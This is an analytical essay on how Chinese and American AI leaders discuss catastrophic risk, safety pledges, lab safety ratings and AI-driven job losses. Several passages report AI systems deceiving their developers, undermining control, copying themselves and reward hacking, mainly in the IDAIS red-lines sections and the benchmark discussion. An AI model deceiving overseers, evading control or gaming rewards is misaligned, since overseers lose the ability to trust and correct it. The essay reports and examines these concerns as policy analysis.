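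Logogram finds the concern reasonable but many of the proposals fuzzy. For example, a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls the same approach extremely difficult a paragraph later.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At each meeting, Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts spend a few days together and agree on a statement, which they have often presented to officials. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the series' own account.

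At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
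- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

The other bans depend on the ban on deception, because a safety test proves little if the model can deceive the tester. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not violate the bans. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

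Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed this statement, as did Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, RealAI's chief executive. Zhang's signature is an exception to Chan's claim about Chinese founders, although Zhang was endorsing a group's words. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that neither Zhang nor Li had previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI, and that signing did not commit their companies to any concrete measure.

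The red line on self-improvement is now relevant to Zhipu's own plans because it covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, the purpose of the company's "fully self-training" system. Zhipu does not appear to have crossed the line, since people still direct Tang Jie's small loop, but a model that designed and trained its successor without human approval would cross it.

In Venice that September, the participants asked governments to treat AI safety as a "global public good" and to keep cooperating on it while competing over AI's capabilities. They proposed an international body to prepare for AI emergencies, and research into how states could check each other's safety claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asked developers of the most capable models for a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that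 the design is safe. The signatories included Tang and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception by AI systems. The scientists said that some current systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that an international body could verify, and research into systems designed to be safe from the start. Zhou and Xue took part. The scientists also met senior executives of Chinese technology companies, whom the organisers did not name in their account.

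Zhang, who is Chinese, was the only head of a frontier lab to sign at the first three meetings. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, although all three had signed the extinction statement of May 2023. The venue may partly explain why Zhang was there, since he signed in the city where his company is based.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mainly about how people might misuse AI. The participants warned that criminals and other groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They mentioned loss of control as one of the risks still to come, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

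### What experts said in 2024, and what has changed

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares public statements by experts and officials in the two countries. Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, and used the results to find further keywords, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the American side, they focused on politicians and testimony to government bodies.

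Similar fears appeared in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and a Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The committee also listed content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks of AI, and the American material contained nothing similar to that.

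Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so they could not show how common such views were. They described the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority. None of the Chinese statements they quote came from a company, whereas the American ones include Amodei's testimony to the Senate. This is consistent with the idea that Chinese academics warn and founders do not, but the search made that result more likely because the two researchers gave priority to Chinese officials and to academics who advise them.

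At the time, China had announced no plans for a national AI safety institute. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test Chinese models itself. They thought the government backed the association mostly to have a part in international discussions.

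Official documents have become more explicit too. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under China's internet regulator did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

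Some of this language resembles the academics' earlier wording. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms that included always keeping AI under human control, and Xi Jinping used almost the same words in Shanghai in July 2026. The phrase is too general to prove that Xue's committee was the source.

### Why professors warn and founders mostly don't

In China, professors give most of the public warnings, officials have begun to use similar language, and founders talk mainly about what their models can do. One reason professors speak up may be that raising problems is part of a senior academic's job. Singer and colleagues describe academics in China as a main channel for policy ideas and say they often advise high-level Party leaders. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xi has sent Yao a public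 letter of praise.

Logogram says that savvy people in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, but that scholars have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. The scholars' warnings about catastrophic risk are therefore some evidence of what they believe, though readers cannot tell what they have left out.

Founders have more to lose than academics by warning about AI. The government requires companies that offer generative AI to carry out safety and security evaluations, so a founder who calls his own product dangerous could invite closer inspection. He might also frighten investors, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Hubinger spoke out about extinction shortly before Anthropic's planned share offering. Academics can have commercial interests too. Zhang Bo's company sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a reason to stress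 their faults.

Academics also meet foreign colleagues who take these risks seriously. Logogram considers it plausible that some Chinese academics speak up partly to be seen as members of a global class of far-sighted experts. That could help explain recent converts, but not Huang, whose article on the superbrain appeared eight years before the first IDAIS meeting. Most of Logogram's sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so the warnings are not mainly meant to impress foreigners.

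Founders may be less worried. Jie Cai, who researches AI safety at Tsinghua, said that the industry often ignores such discussions because it still thinks AI is at a very early stage. Minval Politika took the remark from a *New York Times* report. If Cai is right, many founders would say little about catastrophe even if speaking about it could not hurt them politically or commercially.

Academics do not all agree. An article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy treats American talk of "existential risks" as strategic, because it presents the big American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The centre's head, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. According to MIRI, the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, called in April 2025 for the two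 countries to rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI".

### The American comparison

In the American debate, company heads and scientists often give the same warnings. Amodei and Bengio both testified about extreme risks to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two best-known academics in the debate, work in Canada. In June 2025 Bengio, who was launching a non-profit to build "honest" AI, warned that current models were already deceiving, cheating and lying (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*).

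More people at AI companies now speak publicly about catastrophic risk, including Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. In November 2026 he wrote that people could lose control of a superintelligence and that the industry should leave its "default path". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered his post alongside Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

Academics therefore play a different role in each country. Americans who suspect that Amodei's warnings are advertising can turn to Hinton or Bengio, who have no frontier model to sell. Chinese audiences hear warnings from Yao and Zeng, but rarely hear the people who build China's leading models confirm them. That may make the danger seem more theoretical in China than in the United States, even though Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks".

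### Tang Jie's two jobs

Tang is both a Tsinghua professor and the founder of Zhipu. In 2024 he signed the Venice statement, which warns that loss of control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". His remarks about Zhipu's work have been much narrower, covering only security constraints and new risks for human oversight.

Tang sounds more alarmed among scientists than he does when discussing his company, but the two roles are hard to separate. IDAIS lists him under both titles, so he did not sign only as a professor. A group also chose the Venice wording, whereas the later remarks were his own. He raised the problem of oversight about ten months after Zhipu went public, which suggests that the need to sell shares had not silenced him on such risks.

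Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, which refers to existential risk, with no professorship beside his name. Both men endorsed a grave warning while running a company. Each signed alongside scientists, many of them foreign, and no signatory had to defend the text alone.

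## Safety research and spending as talking points

The declarations that Tang Jie and Zhang Peng signed call for AI safety, and most of China's leading AI companies have promised it too. The Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing attack and disorder). ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates it as "safety/security" to avoid choosing between them.

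A Chinese executive who promises anquan may mean that his chatbot will say nothing the Communist Party forbids, that hackers cannot take it over or use it as a weapon, or that it will pursue the goals its developers intended. English readers who see "AI safety" tend to think of the third meaning, alignment.

### One promise, three readings

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a pledge titled 人工智能安全承诺 under the AI Industry Alliance of China. In the English version, they promised "AI safety and security". An alignment researcher could read this as a promise to check whether models deceive their developers, a security engineer as a promise to keep hackers out, and an official as a promise that chatbots won't question the Party's position on Taiwan.

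The companies also promised red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly. What that promise means depends on what counts as bad behaviour. In March 2025 China's internet regulator issued standards that require companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. One set of sample questions treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity.

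Colville asked Chinese models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. All three praised government policy, but only Alibaba's named any programmes. The test was tiny, but it illustrates the problem with the word "safety". Colville saw Zhipu's and DeepSeek's answers as failures, yet judged by the sample questions, they were safer than Alibaba's.

Scott Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) is more hopeful about the pledge, finding it very similar to the commitments that AI companies from several countries made in Seoul in May 2024. The Chinese companies promised to look for severe threats and to be open about what their most advanced models can do, which goes well beyond political content. Colville replies that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the regulator's standards, so they knew what anquan meant at home.

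Singer and Colville can both be right, because Singer describes what the companies promised and Colville describes what the regulator makes them test. But a company can't legally launch a model in China without meeting the regulator's standards, so an executive who says his model has passed its safety tests is probably talking mostly about content.

The official Chinese meaning of "safety" is widening. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, observed that foreign safety tests emphasised frontier risks and malicious intentions while Chinese ones emphasised compliance with domestic laws and values, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own benchmark, *AI Safety in China #26* reports. It is still hard to tell what executives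 mean when they use official terms. For example, "controllable" (可控), another common word in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

Even a new safety department can be ambiguous evidence of safety work. TechNode (2026) reported in August that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and safety under a former TikTok executive. TechNode described its work as finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Some of that work could make a model safer, but a company would need to do all of it even if safety were not a goal.

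### Promises to stop and promises to test

The most demanding safety promises in America were about when a lab would stop development. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for their dangers. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

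Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In some cases, they made the pledges depend on what competitors do. Such conditional pledges give the least protection when the race is closest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, so a company may stop even without a firm pledge.

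The Chinese pledge of December 2024 was mainly about testing models and being open about what they can do. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Signatories promised to develop frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, though more signed later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found compliance patchy around the world but said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. DeepSeek, which had signed the December 2024 pledge, was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments.

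Zhipu still had no published safety framework by July 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, according to the Future of Life Institute. Nor did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Not publishing a framework also protects a company from criticism for weakening it. Anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies and see what it gave up, but outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu's internal rules have become stricter or looser.

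### What the labs spend

OpenAI made the best-known spending promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%.

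The promise was also unclear. Quartz reported that, according to one source, OpenAI never established whether it meant 20% of its computing power each year for four years, or 5% each year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz, so these details are less certain than the team's closure. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, and planned to fold the team's work into broader research.

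By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). The same article reported that staff had nine days to test the GPT-4o model before launch, and that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in early 2026 the company also broke up this seven-person team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity.

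Closing a team does not prove that a company spends less on safety, because the team's members may do the same work elsewhere. OpenAI moved the people in two of these teams to other parts of the company. But outsiders can no longer count them or verify a claim by a chief executive that safety is now everyone's job.

No leading lab in either country seems to publish a current, comparable figure for the share of its staff or computing power devoted to safety. The Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators do not include one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close any lab is to spending a third of its research budget on safety, as the 2024 Beijing statement proposed.

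Public spending is easier to see and looks small beside what companies spend on infrastructure. The Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame artificial intelligence"), published by Delo, puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. American developers had released 59 notable models the year before, while British developers had released one. China has no central AI safety body whose budget could be compared with these.

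### What the labs publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Nine of those 31 models had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857.

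The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than a count of their most important models would, because they averaged about 95 releases each and few of those can have been major new systems. The companies may also have tested models privately, for the regulator or for themselves. Even so, nine results at or before launch is very few for companies that had promised openness about their models.

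CAICT tests Chinese models but discloses little about particular companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that the tests found high safety and security risks and that most of the published results are anonymous. CAICT's benchmark has included topics such as "Appeal for power", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

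Some Chinese companies began to disclose more in 2026. Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying a release for this reason. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work.

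The delay also suited Zhipu commercially, because holding a model back as dangerous implies that it is powerful. Zhipu was promoting GLM-5.3 as a tool for cybersecurity defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. The charge that Anthropic's warnings are marketing applies equally to Zhipu's warning, and is inconclusive in both cases.

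The danger in this case was hacking, so Zhipu's announcement is better evidence of concern about cybersecurity than about alignment. The same may be true of Moonshot, since a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) for October mentions its Kimi model curbing "cyber offense". Another headline that month is about DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. This work is closer to alignment, although developers also have a commercial reason to want agents that do what they are asked.

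### Independent ratings

The broadest rating of labs in both countries is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get each company's overall score. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

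| Company | Score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
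| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not rated | F | F |

The three specialist American labs lead clearly, but the other companies do not divide by country, since Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than xAI. In the "current harms" column, which relies heavily on tests of how models behave, Zhipu and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta. All three Chinese companies failed "risk assessment", which covers how companies test for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check the results. The Chinese companies therefore trail by much more in what they show about their testing than in how their models perform.

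No company did well at preparing for AI that matches or exceeds people. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had also given only Ds and Fs in this area to the eight companies it rated. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the reviewers found this "jarring" in companies openly pursuing superintelligence.

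Tegmark blamed a lack of regulation, but that does not easily explain the Chinese results, because Chinese companies face extensive rules. The 2026 index attributes their ratings largely to those rules. Its reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Rules evidently raise standards only for the risks they cover, and China's have mostly covered content.

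The index is biased toward companies that publish, so a company that tested carefully but published nothing would score badly. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. But two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. These two indicators can't explain a gap of more than a full grade, but they might affect the order of companies with scores as close as Zhipu's and Alibaba's.

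In December 2026 the American start-up Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests models directly on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8% of the time and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Models from Zhipu, Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, so a lab can get a good grade for its paperwork and still release a model that does poorly in safety tests.

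### Why Chinese labs do less in public

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute offers one explanation for the gap. He told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect American labs to work out the hardest parts of alignment and security first, and "think they can piggyback on that work". For example, if an American lab spent years discovering how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then published the method, a Chinese lab could use it at a fraction of the cost.

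Reusing safety research published by American labs is a reasonable strategy, but it doesn't work for testing. Anthropic's tests of Claude cannot show whether GLM will help someone build a weapon, because the two models were trained differently. Reuse could explain why Chinese companies do little original alignment research, but not why they publish so few test results. The strategy also depends on American labs solving the problems first and publishing the solutions, so it would stop working for a Chinese lab that took the lead. Chorzempa was describing how the labs think and did not quote an executive saying it.

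In October 2026, ChinaTalk argued instead that the main obstacle in China is a lack of money. It estimated that Western donors give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year, while independent safety work in China has "basically no money". Chinese graduates who worry about AI are also still expected to find conventional jobs eventually.

The article traces the shortage partly to two laws from 2016. The Charity Law gave charities a clearer legal status but placed their work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which favours established causes such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities supervise them. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

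Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. A Chinese safety group that wanted to criticise AI companies would therefore be raising money in a country where most donations come from companies. The state pays for most of the rest of the field through bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a risk management framework with Concordia AI but also builds its own models.

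ChinaTalk's account explains the shortage of independent researchers better than it explains the behaviour of companies. Charity law doesn't stop Alibaba, which has a 380 billion yuan infrastructure plan, from hiring safety researchers or publishing test results. The shortage may still affect companies indirectly. In the West, independent groups test the labs' models, embarrass labs that break promises, and train people whom the labs later hire. Chinese companies face fewer such groups at home.

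*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons inside the companies: Chinese labs treat safety largely as a matter of compliance, and their shortage of computing power leaves less for testing. If computing power were the main constraint, Alibaba should do much better than its smaller Chinese rivals, but in the 2026 index it scored well above DeepSeek and almost the same as Zhipu. A shortage of computing power also does not explain why a company would leave its safety framework unpublished.

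## What leaders say about job losses

AI could put many people out of work even if it does what its developers intend. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By late 2026 Altman was saying there would be no jobs apocalypse, while Amodei had softened his warning and then strengthened it again. The clearest Chinese warning of this kind came from Chen Deli, the DeepSeek researcher who spoke in Wuzhen in November 2025.

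| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years, with unemployment of 10–20% |
| November 2025 | Chen Deli, DeepSeek | AI starts replacing some jobs in 5–10 years, and possibly most in 10–20 |
| May 2026 | Amodei | Automating 90% of a job makes people about ten times as productive |
| May 2026 | Liang, in the leaked transcript | AI that keeps learning could replace everyone; no date |
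| May 2026 | Altman | No "jobs apocalypse" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Lasting job losses may be intrinsic to AI |
| October 2026 | Altman | Still no apocalypse, but substantial short-term disruption |
| November 2026 | Tao Lin, Anthropic researcher | Nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable |

### Amodei and Altman revise their forecasts

Amodei's original warning covered technology, finance, law and consulting, and he told companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He repeated his forecast of one to five years in a television interview that November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, which moved the end of the forecast from May to November 2030. He predicted in the interview that AI would first help junior staff with tasks like summarising documents and preparing financial reports,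 and later replace them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, describes how Amodei's emphasis later changed. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass with no work or very low pay. In May he was more optimistic, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient.

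Suppose ten lawyers review 1,000 contracts a year, and AI takes over 90% of the work on each contract. The ten can now review 10,000. They all keep their jobs if clients want 10,000 reviews at the new, lower price, but if clients want only 5,000, the firm needs five lawyers.

In June Amodei returned to his warning, writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". This is compatible with the May statement, because the lawyers are safe only while AI cannot do the last 10%. They also need time to find the extra clients. Lichtenberg points out that Amodei has repeatedly said AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, which would give the lawyers less time to do so.

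Altman retreated further. In 2025 he warned that many jobs would disappear completely, according to Tencent Tech, the news outlet that edited the leaked DeepSeek transcript. At a conference in Sydney in late May 2026, he admitted that the widespread loss of white-collar jobs he had expected had not happened and that his intuition about AI's economic effects had been wrong. He said the industry had underestimated the value of people in economic life. Claims Journal reported his new view that week under the headline *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026).

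By October Altman was distinguishing between tasks and jobs. NDTV's *Sam Altman's "Chronic Disappointment" In MBA Students* reported that he told Stanford's business school AI would do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster than people. Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students* adds that he thought the change might be slower than some forecasts. If OpenAI builds AGI as its charter defines it, Altman's optimism will be justified only if customers keep paying for human work that a machine could do better, or people find new work that it cannot do. His Sydney remark gives some reason to expect customers to keep paying for nurses and sales staff, but less reason to expect them to keep paying for an accountant who checks invoices.

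### Share offerings and the change of tone

Business Insider linked the industry's milder tone to the share offerings that AI companies were preparing, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). Tencent Tech also attributed the change to public hostility to AI and to employment data that showed no sign of a jobs apocalypse. The timing of the share offerings fits Altman's statements better than those of Amodei, who repeated his warning about job losses in June, five months before Anthropic went public.

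A share offering can also give executives a reason to forecast job losses. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical account of the industry, says Anthropic's regulatory filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers. Investors who take that figure seriously are betting that AI will do much of the work those workers do now. Knowing that an executive needs to please investors is therefore not enough to predict whether they will warn about jobs or reassure people.

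Amodei seems to have worried about job losses before Anthropic existed. While he still worked at OpenAI, he reportedly suggested in an internal chat that immersive video games might help prevent social upheaval if AI left millions without jobs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* credits the story to *The Wall Street Journal*. He had no Anthropic shares at the time, so he was not trying to raise their value.

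Anthropic's own economic scenarios are milder than Amodei's 2025 warning. The company published three of them two months before it went public. In the most extreme, AI leaves nearly one in five knowledge workers without a job by 2030, Truthdig reports. If knowledge workers made up half the workforce, almost 10% of all workers would lose their jobs, which is close to the bottom of the range Amodei had urged everyone to prepare for.

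### Chen Deli in Wuzhen

Chen divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each, according to Geopolitechs. For the next three to five years, he expected a "honeymoon" in which people would use AI to solve harder problems. He said companies should act as "evangelists" during this period and make the technology available to everyone. In five to ten years, he expected AI to begin replacing some jobs. Companies should then become "whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value.

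Chen said that in ten to twenty years AI might replace human labour on a wide scale and even destabilise the social order. Companies would then have to act as "guardians", protecting people and helping to rebuild society's framework. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* uses the translation "defenders" instead of "guardians".

He also explained why he did not expect AI to create enough new jobs to replace the old ones, as earlier industrial revolutions had. He said earlier inventions were tools that people directed, while AI can become an intelligence in its own right and may surpass people, so it could do the new jobs too. Chen said complete freedom from work might sound like a blessing but would profoundly challenge society. He thought the profits involved made it unrealistic to stop or slow AI, and said one could even measure the AI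 revolution's success by whether it replaced "the vast majority of human jobs", according to tech360.tv.

Chen and Amodei disagree most about the late 2020s. Amodei's original forecast, which runs to May 2030, included a possible unemployment crisis in years when Chen expected AI mostly to help people at work. Chen expected this honeymoon to end between late 2028 and late 2030. Chen's longer-term forecast is bleaker than Amodei's 2025 warning because it covers most human work, not just entry-level office jobs.

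Chen spoke in Liang's place, so his remarks carry more weight than an employee's private opinion, but they are not Liang's own forecast. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, was not standing in for an executive when he told the non-profit Palisade Research that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* presents this as his personal assessment. He expected superhuman AI around the end of 2027, though permanent unemployment could take longer.

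RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) describes the conference where Chen spoke as government-organised, so discussing AI and unemployment was evidently not forbidden in China. Tencent's research institute has also discussed the subject in public. Its May 2026 forum in Hong Kong included "employment reshaping" among the main topics, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026).

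Chen's warning may have been easier to accept because he placed the worst a decade or more away, gave no unemployment rate and discussed the duties of companies, not of the government. A Chinese chief executive who predicted 20% unemployment by 2030 would be describing a crisis that today's officials would have to answer for.

### Liang on replacing everyone

Six months after Wuzhen, according to the leaked transcript, Liang told investors that AI could not yet replace their employees. He said it already outperformed people when it had complete instructions and all the background to a task, but that an employer could never supply all of that. In the Chinese text, he gives the example of a manager who asks someone to fetch Xiao Wang. An employee who has been there two months knows who that is, but the manager would have to tell an AI system Xiao Wang's job, where he is and how to find him.

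Continual learning would remove this obstacle. Liang said that if AI could spend two months learning a company's ways as a new employee does, it "could replace everyone under heaven", in Wu's translation. "Under heaven" is a literal translation of 天下, an ordinary Chinese term for the whole world. The transcription software may have altered his wording, but Liang develops the argument over several sentences, so the general meaning is fairly clear.

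Wu objects in his notes that a single technical advance won't make jobs vanish. He expects companies to divide work into tasks such as collecting, drafting, checking and signing, and to give AI the ones that are easy to verify and reverse. People would keep the high-risk judgements and the final responsibility. This is close to Amodei's hopeful picture from May, in which people do the 10% that AI can't. Liang argues that one missing ability explains much of what AI can't do, so people could lose the remaining work too once AI acquires it.

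Chen, speaking publicly for DeepSeek, was gloomier than its founder, Liang, was in a private meeting with investors. Chen gave dates and warned of social disorder. Liang gave a condition but no date, and discussed the replacement of workers as a measure of what AI could do. ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. If DeepSeek's people avoided sounding pessimistic mainly because they feared officials, Liang should have been gloomier in private than Chen was in public. But the two may simply have different opinions, and Liang's audience had come to hear about opportunities.

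Other Chinese executives have described AI taking over work as a benefit. When Eddie Wu of Alibaba set out his path to superintelligence in September 2025, he expected AGI to free people from most of their daily work, the same prospect that troubled Chen. Liang hoped that robots would eventually do housework and look after the elderly. In an ageing country, robot carers may sound more like relief from a labour shortage than a threat to jobs, though Liang did not make that argument.

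### Who should deal with unemployment

Amodei's June essay offered two sets of remedies, ifeng reports. In the first, governments would soften the shock of job losses by collecting better data on AI and jobs, giving employers tax breaks for keeping staff, subsidising training and improving job-matching services. They would also provide wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

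The second set of proposals would share the gains if AI permanently reduced the demand for human labour. Governments would pay a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the companies concerned or higher taxes on capital gains. Amodei also proposed giving everyone a capital account, so that the whole population would own part of the wealth AI creates.

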